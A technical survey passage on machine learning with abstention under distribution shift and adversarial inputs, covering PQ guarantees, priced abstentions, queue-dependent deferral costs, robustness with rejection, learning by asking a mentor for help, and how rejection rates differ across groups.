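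### Faster learning than the PQ guarantee

The part of the priced bound that doesn't depend on the attacker shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, while the PQ guarantee's ε shrinks like √(d/n). Doubling the data roughly halves that part of the priced bound but reduces ε by less than a third. Reaching 1% takes about 33,000 training inputs and as many test inputs for the priced method, and about 4.6 million of each for the PQ guarantee.

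A PQ guarantee implies a priced one, but a weaker one. In the example, the PQ learner makes errors on at most 5.9% of the batch and rejects at most 5.9% plus the altered 40%. With α at 0.1, its loss is at most 0.059 + 0.1 × 0.459, or about 0.105, instead of 0.044. For some classes, no algorithm can close this gap by improving the PQ guarantee, because √(d/n) is the best possible rate.

Going the other way loses almost nothing. Kalai and Kanade build an artificial test set in which each input comes from Q with a small probability λ and from P otherwise. They then choose α so that (1 − λ) × α = λ, which makes a rejection on P exactly as expensive as an error on Q:

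loss on the mixture ≥ λ × (rejection rate on P + error rate on Q).

The mixture is within λ of P in total variation distance, so the priced bound limits its expected loss to αλ plus the usual d/n term. Dividing by λ gives

expected (rejection rate on P + error rate on Q) ≤ α + (d/n term)/λ.

If λ is about √(d/n), both terms on the right are too, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the PQ rate. With 100,000 inputs of each kind and half of the training inputs set aside for the mixture, the best λ is about 8%, and the sum is at most about 17% on average. The same method can therefore protect honest inputs if the operator runs it on a mixture, though only at the slower rate.

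The difference between the rates comes from inputs that are rare in training and common in use. Suppose photos of one kind make up 1% of P and nearly all of Q. The training data holds about 1,000 of them, and if d is 10, a rule that fits all 1,000 may still get about 1% of such photos wrong. A PQ learner that answers on these photos gets about 1% of Q wrong, and one that abstains on them rejects 1% of P. Either way, its error and rejection rates add up to about 1%, while d/n is only 0.01%.

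The priced bound avoids this dilemma. The total variation distance in the example is 0.99, so the bound already allows a loss of almost α on every input. The learner can answer if α is above 1% and abstain if it is below. Part of the faster rate therefore comes from moving a loss that the PQ guarantee counts against the learner into the term for the difference between P and Q.

That term can be much too large when familiar inputs only change in frequency. Kalai and Kanade also prove a finer bound, in which α multiplies only the part of Q that exceeds k times P, and the d/n term is multiplied by k. The factor k is enough because an input that is at most k times as common in use as in training can cause at most k times as many errors. In the mushroom example, nine familiar species are each ten times as common in use as in training, and one new species makes up 10% of the inputs. With a total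 variation distance of 0.91, d at 10, n at 100,000 and α at 0.5, the basic bound on expected loss is about 0.46. Setting k to 10 lowers it to 0.5 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.0036, or about 0.09.

### Paying for abstentions round by round

Min-max abstention works on a batch, while *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) studies a stream in which an attacker may choose every input and label. The learner consults a fixed set of N experts, which can be any rules that give a yes-or-no answer. Each abstention adds α to the learner's loss, and the learner sees the correct label after every round, even if it abstained.

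Each expert has a weight, which shrinks by a fixed factor whenever the expert is wrong. If the answer with more weight behind it has a share p of the total, the learner abstains with probability 2(1 − p) and otherwise gives that answer. With 70% of the weight on "yes", it abstains 60% of the time and answers "yes" the other 40%. It always answers when the experts all agree and always abstains when the weight is evenly split. The learner must randomize because an attacker who could predict each decision could make its excess loss grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

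For α below 1/2, the learner's expected loss over the whole stream, now a total rather than a share, exceeds the number of errors of the best expert by at most

ln N / (2(1 − 2α)).

With 1,000 experts, the bound is 4.3 if α is 0.1 and 173 if α is 0.49, however long the stream is. A learner that must always answer has a bound of about 1,860 for a million rounds. Abstention helps because a coin toss on an evenly split vote adds 1/2 to the loss on average, while an abstention adds only α. This reduction makes up for the loss from finding out which experts are reliable.

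This limits forced abstention when one of the 1,000 experts is always right. The learner's total expected loss is then at most 4.3, so with α at 0.1 an attacker can force at most 43 abstentions on average, even in a stream of a billion rounds. Each disagreement reveals a label that discredits the experts who were wrong, so the attacker eventually runs out of disagreements to exploit.

If the best expert makes many errors under attack, the learner's loss may be just as high. The bound also grows with the size of the class, N. A neural network with a million 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that ln N is about 11 million, and the bound then exceeds the length of a million-round stream.

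Even very simple classes can be worse still if they contain infinitely many rules. One example is the reagent that works above some exact, unknown temperature. An attacker can always send the midpoint of the range that is still undecided, where either label is possible. The learner loses at least α in every round, or at least 100,000 over a million rounds if α is 0.1. Blanchard and colleagues cite this weakness of thresholds as a reason for studying streams that mix honest and injected inputs. In their model, the midpoint attack adds nothing to a cautious learner's loss, because abstentions on injected inputs carry no penalty.

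The attack is much less serious with a real thermometer, because its precision is limited. If it reads to 0.01 degrees over a range of 100 degrees, there are only about 10,000 possible thresholds, and the attacker runs out of midpoints after about 13 rounds.

Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, study how to decide which of two known distributions produced a set of samples, some of which an attacker may have replaced. Abstaining carries no penalty if an attacker has tampered with the data, but counts as a full error if nobody has.

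Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and a detector has to tell which. It answers "30%" if fewer than 40% of the tosses are heads, "70%" if more than 60% are, and abstains in between. If the true rate is 30%, an attacker who can replace a random fifth of the tosses can raise the share of heads to about 44%, enough to force an abstention. To cause a wrong answer, the attacker would also need about half of the untouched tosses to be heads, and the chance of that falls exponentially as the number of tosses grows. Widening the range in which the detector abstains would make wrong answers rarer still, but the detector would then abstain more often when nobody had interfered.

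A fixed price per abstention suits a laboratory that can repeat a test whenever it suspects tampering, but it has the same gap as the PQ guarantee for a hospital whose doctors must read every rejected scan.

### Whether one price can be right

Kalai and Kanade assume that α is fixed and known in advance, but in practice it may be hard to determine. Franc and colleagues note that errors and abstentions are sometimes measured in different units, such as injuries and working hours. Even when both are measured in dollars, α depends on the kind of error. In the jet-engine study, an escalation cost $45, so α is 0.225 if the error is unneeded maintenance, which cost $200, and 0.0009 if it is a missed failure, which cost $50,000.

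If the true loss from an abstention is m times the α the operator assumed, the system's loss is at most m times the stated bound. Suppose the operator assumes an α of 0.1 and the true value is 0.5. With 40% of the batch altered, the bound rises from 0.044 to 0.218. An operator who had known the true value would have had a bound of 0.204, so the mistake barely weakens the guarantee the system can achieve, but it leads the operator to badly underestimate the possible loss.

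Setting the penalty for an abstention too low can do more harm when there is no attack. If the operator assumes a penalty of 0.01 and the true penalty is 0.5, the bound without an attack rises from 0.0036 to 0.18, because the system may be rejecting legitimate inputs that it could have answered.

A price that differs between inputs causes less difficulty, as long as the operator knows it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule for this case: the system compares each input's chance of error with the price of abstaining on it.

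Forced abstention conflicts most with the assumption that each abstention has the same cost, however many there are. The attack bound uses the same cost for the 40,000th abstention as for the first. Saketos and colleagues derive the best rule for a system in which cases queue for experts. It has the same form as Chow's rule, but replaces α with the cost of one more deferral, including the extra waiting it causes.

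In one version of their model, experts finish a case in each round with probability μ, and every waiting case costs h per round. Clearing a queue of b cases then costs

h × b(b + 1)/(2μ)

on average, and adding one more case raises this by h(b + 1)/μ. If h is 0.001 of an error and μ is 0.5, deferring to an empty queue adds 0.002. With 249 cases already waiting, it adds 0.5, as much as a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. If an attacker forced 40,000 deferrals at once, clearing the queue would cost as much as 1.6 million errors. A fixed α of 0.1 would put the cost at 4,000.

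## Costs that depend on the input, the load and the attacker

How much harm an abstention does can depend on the input as well as on the length of the queue. Abstaining may be the best a system can do when an attacker has painted over most of a road sign, but a good classifier should still read a sign whose colours have only been changed slightly.

### Charging more for rejecting a small change

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, set the cost of a rejection by the size of the attacker's change. Earlier work on small adversarial changes had typically let systems reject any altered input for free. Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most B, and the largest change to any pixel is z. Chen and colleagues consider two schedules for the cost of a rejection:

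step cost = 1 if z ≤ cB, and 0 otherwise

ramp cost = (1 − z/B)ᵗ

The numbers c (between 0 and 1) and t set how quickly the cost falls. If B = 0.4 and c = 0.05, rejecting a change of up to 0.02 costs as much as an error, and rejecting a larger one costs nothing. On a ramp with t = 2, rejecting a change of half the limit costs 0.25.

For each image, the attacker then picks the permitted change that causes the largest loss. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and an abstention has the loss that the schedule assigns to that change. The total robust loss is the average of these largest losses over all images.

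This measure exposed a weakness in CCAT, a defence from 2020. Chen and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images. It scored 75.5% on a standard measure, which counts an image as a success if the system classifies the original correctly and never answers wrongly on an altered version. But for 99.3% of the images, an attacker could make CCAT abstain by changing each pixel by no more than 0.02.

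Chen and colleagues also built a defence, CPR, which abstains when a small further change to the input would change the classifier's answer. Suppose every honest image is at least 0.75B from any boundary where the classifier's answer changes, and CPR abstains within 0.25B of a boundary. A change of up to 0.5B leaves the image outside the abstention zone, so CPR still answers correctly. A larger change, up to the full B, can carry the image at most 0.25B past the boundary, where CPR abstains, so the attacker can force an abstention but never an error.

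Real classifiers behave less regularly. The table gives the total robust loss for attacks stronger than those used in training. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photos.

| Defence | Digits, only rejections of unaltered images cost 1 | Digits, step cost with c = 0.05 | Colour photos, step cost with c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 0.245 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Best of the other older defences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.849 |
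| CPR (better of two versions) | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.781 |

CPR greatly improved results on digits, but on colour photos the attacker still succeeded against 78% of images. CPR also did worse than several older defences on digits when the attack was no stronger than in training and the cost followed a ramp with t = 2, because it tends to reject images with large changes that other systems could classify.

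Training programs minimise a stand-in for the true loss that is easier to work with. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) analyses which stand-ins lead to the right classifier when attackers alter the inputs and the classifier may abstain.

Operators will disagree about the right schedule, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the loss under the step cost for every value of c. An operator can use that curve to calculate the total for other schedules that fall from 1 to 0. For a straight ramp (t = 1), the total is the average height of the curve.

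Both schedules measure how avoidable a rejection was, not how much harm it does. A patient still needs a result even if an attacker has heavily altered their scan, and a driver still has to take over if the car can't recognize a sign. The definition of total robust loss works with any schedule, so an operator could assign a loss of at least α to every rejection, however large the change. But an operator can calculate the total only in tests, because in use nobody has the original image to compare with the altered one.

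### Answering when the inputs have changed only slightly

Small changes matter even more for a learner that must answer or refuse a whole test set. Early methods of this kind compared test-set averages with training averages, which made them very easy to disrupt. Suppose the average square of some reading is 1 in training. If an attacker changes one of 10,000 test readings to 1,000, the average square in the test set rises to about 101, and the learner refuses the whole set.

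A tolerant learner must answer whenever the total variation distance between P and Q is at most a set tolerance, θ. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gives one way to build such a learner from a PQ learner:

1. Run the PQ learner and measure what share of the test inputs it would reject.
2. If the share is above a limit, refuse the whole test set. The limit is the learner's rejection rate on P, plus θ, plus a margin for sampling error.
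3. Otherwise, answer every input, including those the PQ learner would have rejected.

Suppose the PQ learner has an error rate of 1% on Q and a rejection rate of 1% on P, θ is 5%, and the margin is 1%. The limit is then 7%. If the learner answers, its error rate is at most 8%, because in the worst case it is wrong on every input whose rejection was overruled. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, for the same reason that a cap on rejections causes errors.

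Above the limit, the tolerant learner can also switch abruptly to refusing everything. An attacker can cause this by replacing 8% of the inputs with ones that the PQ learner rejects, even though the PQ learner on its own would still answer most of the honest inputs. Tolerance therefore protects against weak attackers and accidental changes, but not against anyone who can exceed the limit.

If no rule in the class is exactly right, the PQ bound weakens sharply because it grows with the square root of the sum of the best rule's errors on P and Q. If that sum is 1%, its square root is 10%. A second method in the same work avoids the square root. It searches for a quantity computed from the inputs whose average square is far larger in the test set than in training. It then removes inputs for which the quantity exceeds a cut-off, chosen so that test inputs above it greatly outnumber training inputs,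 and repeats this until no such quantity remains. In the earlier example, it would remove the single reading of 1,000 and keep the other 9,999. The method's error is at most 2θ, plus a small margin, plus a constant multiple of the 1%.

This method also accepts a test set if no kind of input is more than twice as common in use as in training, even though the total variation distance can then be as high as 0.5. It therefore tolerates more change in the mix of familiar inputs. However, the proofs cover only a few idealised training distributions, such as the bell curve, and real images or sensor readings may not resemble any of them.

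### When the price rises with the queue

Tolerance makes a system answer despite small changes in its inputs, and a busy queue can make it answer despite large ones. Saketos and colleagues prove that, in their model, the cost of one more deferral never falls as the experts' queue grows. For each level of confidence, the best policy is therefore to defer only while the queue is below a certain length.

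An attacker can exploit this. The following derivation is original and combines a rising price with Chow's rule. Suppose

α = 0.05 + 0.001 × number of cases waiting.

When the queue is empty, α is 0.05, so the system defers a case that has a 20% chance of error. When 250 cases are waiting, α is 0.3, so the system answers the same case itself. It defers a case with a chance of error p only while fewer than (p − 0.05)/0.001 cases are waiting, which is 150 cases when p is 20%.

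Of the hospital's 1,000 scans, 800 have a 1% chance of error, 150 have a 12% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. Suppose the reviewers get 5% of deferred scans wrong and an attacker holds the queue at a chosen length.

| Cases waiting | α | Honest scans deferred | Errors by the system | Errors by reviewers | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 200 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 250 | 0.30 | 50 | 26 | 2.5 | 28.5 |
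| 400 | 0.45 | 0 | 46 | 0 | 46 |

The attacker has turned a denial of service into a source of mistakes. They can hold the queue at 400 cases by sending inputs on which the system does no better than a coin toss, because the system defers such inputs until 450 cases are waiting. With 400 waiting, no honest scan joins the queue, so the reviewers work only on the attacker's cases and those already there.

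The rule is still sensible. With α fixed at 0.05, the system would keep deferring, and the queue would grow without limit if cases arrived faster than reviewers cleared them. Letting α rise stops the queue at about 450, and the honest scans fare no worse than they would under a system that never abstains. The rising α also makes the attack harder to sustain, because honest deferrals no longer help fill the queue and the attacker must replace every case that the reviewers clear.

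That reassurance holds only if the estimated chances of error are right, and an attacker chooses inputs for which they are wrong. The PQ guarantee doesn't help, because it covers errors only on inputs that the learner decided to answer. In the example with 100,000 inputs and 40% altered, the learner may reject 45.9% of the batch. If reviewers can take only 10% of the batch and the classifier answers the other rejected inputs, the bound on errors rises from 5.9% to 41.8%.

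Lykouris and Weng point out that a fixed deferral rule, which ignores the queue, also has drawbacks. It causes long delays at busy times, and at quiet times it leaves mistakes that idle reviewers could have caught. An attacker's effect on other posts depends on which waiting posts the algorithm counts when deciding whether to defer a new one. Lykouris and Weng's basic algorithm counts only posts of the same type, so a flood of one type does not directly make posts of another type less likely to be deferred. A later version, for platforms with too many types to track separately, groups types that take similar time to review and counts all waiting posts in the group. In that version, fake posts of one type can keep genuine posts of another type in the same group out of the queue.

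### Limiting both harm and requests for help

The rising price limits the queue, but the system makes more errors as a result. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask when a system can keep both errors and requests for help low. In each round, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never learns how large that chance was. The goal is for the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero.

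Without further assumptions, an agent that rarely asks a mentor for help can't be guaranteed to avoid catastrophe nearly as reliably as the mentor would. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has its own correct action, and knowing one section's action reveals nothing about the others. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times learns the correct action for at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess and is wrong about half the time, which comes to about 450,000 rounds. If each wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one throughout, while a mentor who knew the correct actions would never cause one.

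Plaut and colleagues prove that success is possible under three conditions:

- **A safe mentor.** The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it is worth little if the mentor is often wrong.
- **Advice that carries over.** If the agent reuses the mentor's advice from another input, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two inputs.
- **A learnable mentor.** The mentor follows a fixed rule from a known class. If the attacker can choose exact inputs, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an attacker can force on the best possible learner. Even thresholds on a line lack this, because of the midpoint attack. A finite VC dimension is enough if the attacker can't concentrate the inputs too heavily in any small region.

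The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that recommends an action for each input. The agent follows the recommendation if the mentor has already chosen that action for a similar input, and asks for help otherwise. It also occasionally asks at random so that the algorithm can keep learning. The algorithm makes few mistakes, and each carries little risk because the same action was right for a similar input.

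*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, even if some mistakes are permanent. The mentor in this comparison starts from the same position but makes their own choices, so an agent that crashes early can't meet the standard just by acting well afterwards.

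The follow-up also bounds the number of requests. If D numbers describe each input, the bound over T rounds grows like T^((2D+1)/(2D+2)). For a million rounds, that is about 31,600 requests if D is 1 and about 534,000 if D is 10, ignoring constants. The bound on added risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2D+2)). Reducing that factor to 1% takes 100 million rounds if D is 1, and 10⁴⁴ if D is 10. These results show that the goal is achievable in principle. But a photo has thousands of pixels, so the bounds give no useful figure for an image filter unless each image can be described with very few numbers.

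Unlike the PQ guarantee, they do limit total abstentions under attack. Each answer from the mentor makes the surrounding inputs familiar, so an attacker has to keep finding inputs unlike all the earlier ones, and in a limited space the attacker eventually runs out. The limit rises as the space grows. If an attacker can make each of two readings range ten times as widely, there is room for about 100 times as many unfamiliar inputs.

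However, the limit applies to the whole run, not to any single hour, so an attacker could send most of the unfamiliar inputs on the first day. In the model, the mentor answers each request at once and never tires, so there is no queue to overload.

### Choosing a rule that people will respond to

In the attacks discussed so far, the operator chose the abstention rule without predicting how attackers would respond to it. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies an operator who announces a rule knowing that people will react to it. Applicants can make themselves look better qualified than they are, at a cost that rises with the size of the change, and they benefit only if the system accepts them. The operator's loss is 1 for each error and α for each abstention.

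In one of their examples, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and applicants above 0 are qualified. Applicants will raise their apparent score by up to 1 if that gets them accepted. A system that accepts everyone with an apparent score of 0 or above therefore accepts all the unqualified applicants with true scores between −1 and 0. They make up a quarter of all applicants, so the system's loss is 0.25.

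If the system instead abstains on apparent scores between −1 and 1, with α at 0.2, an unqualified applicant would need to reach 1 to be accepted, which is too far to be worthwhile. The system abstains on the quarter of applicants who score between −1 and 0, so its loss falls to 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. Qualified applicants between 0 and 1 now have to raise their apparent scores to 1 to be accepted, and the operator's loss doesn't include the burden this places on them.

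Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the best abstention rule never gives the operator a higher loss than having no option to abstain. The operator could announce the rule "never abstain", and people would respond to it as they would to a system without the option, so the best rule must do at least as well.

This argument holds only if the operator commits to a rule in advance, correctly predicts the response to it and knows the true value of α. It would also hold for attackers who want abstentions rather than acceptance, though the best rule might then be to abstain rarely or never.

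An operator who misjudges what people want can incur a much higher loss. Suppose the system abstains between −1 and 1, as before, but the people it scores want to force abstentions and can shift their scores by up to 1 in either direction. Nearly all of them can get into the abstention range, so the loss is about 0.2. If the resulting queue raises α to 0.5, the loss rises to about 0.5. A system that never abstained would have given these people no reason to change their scores and would have made no errors.

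The same distinction affects how often to abstain. Alkarmi and colleagues show that when people want acceptance, an operator who anticipates manipulation should generally abstain at least as often as one who expects honesty. That advice doesn't apply to attackers who want abstentions. Even among people who want acceptance, abstention can increase manipulation. If applicants can raise their scores by up to 3 and α is 0.2, the best rule halves the number of unqualified applicants who manipulate. But those who still do make much larger changes, so total manipulation by unqualified applicants rises by a quarter.

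### Equal prices and unequal rejection

Even honest people can fare very differently under the same rule. Suppose α is 0.1 for everyone, and the estimated chance of error exceeds that threshold for 2% of the people in a large group and 30% of those in a small one. If the small group makes up a tenth of all users, the overall rejection rate is only 4.8%, but people in the small group have to wait for a human 15 times as often as those in the large one.

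In the example with 100,000 inputs, the PQ guarantee's bound of 5.9% on false rejections would even allow a system to reject every honest member of a group that makes up 5% of users. Goldwasser and colleagues advised against PQ learning where unbalanced rejections could do harm. *Tolerant Algorithms* similarly warns about refusing whole test sets that overlap heavily with minority groups. ConfGuard's calibrated rate has the same limitation as the PQ bound because it is an average over engines.

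Rejecting uncertain cases can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five image and text datasets on which models were known to rely on misleading clues. Abstaining more often raised average accuracy on all five, but the group with the lowest accuracy usually gained less than the others.

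In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases instead of all of them raised the system's accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the next worst. In a task about hair colour in photos of celebrities, abstaining more often lowered the worst group's accuracy, because the system was most confident about the photos it got wrong.

Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid can learn to look for the tube instead. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, which can be dangerous because they may be the ones nobody has diagnosed or treated. If the model is confident about these mistakes, it won't defer those cases to a doctor, whatever the penalty for abstaining.

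Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to train models to be about equally accurate on every group before allowing them to abstain. Abstention then improved accuracy for all the groups. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, and operators often don't have that information.

When the penalty for deferring a case rises with the length of the queue, the system responds to a flood by answering moderately uncertain cases itself. If those cases come mostly from one group, that group's rejection rate falls towards everyone else's. This could look like progress towards fairness even though the group's members may be getting more wrong answers, so an operator has to compare the groups' error rates as well as their rejection rates.
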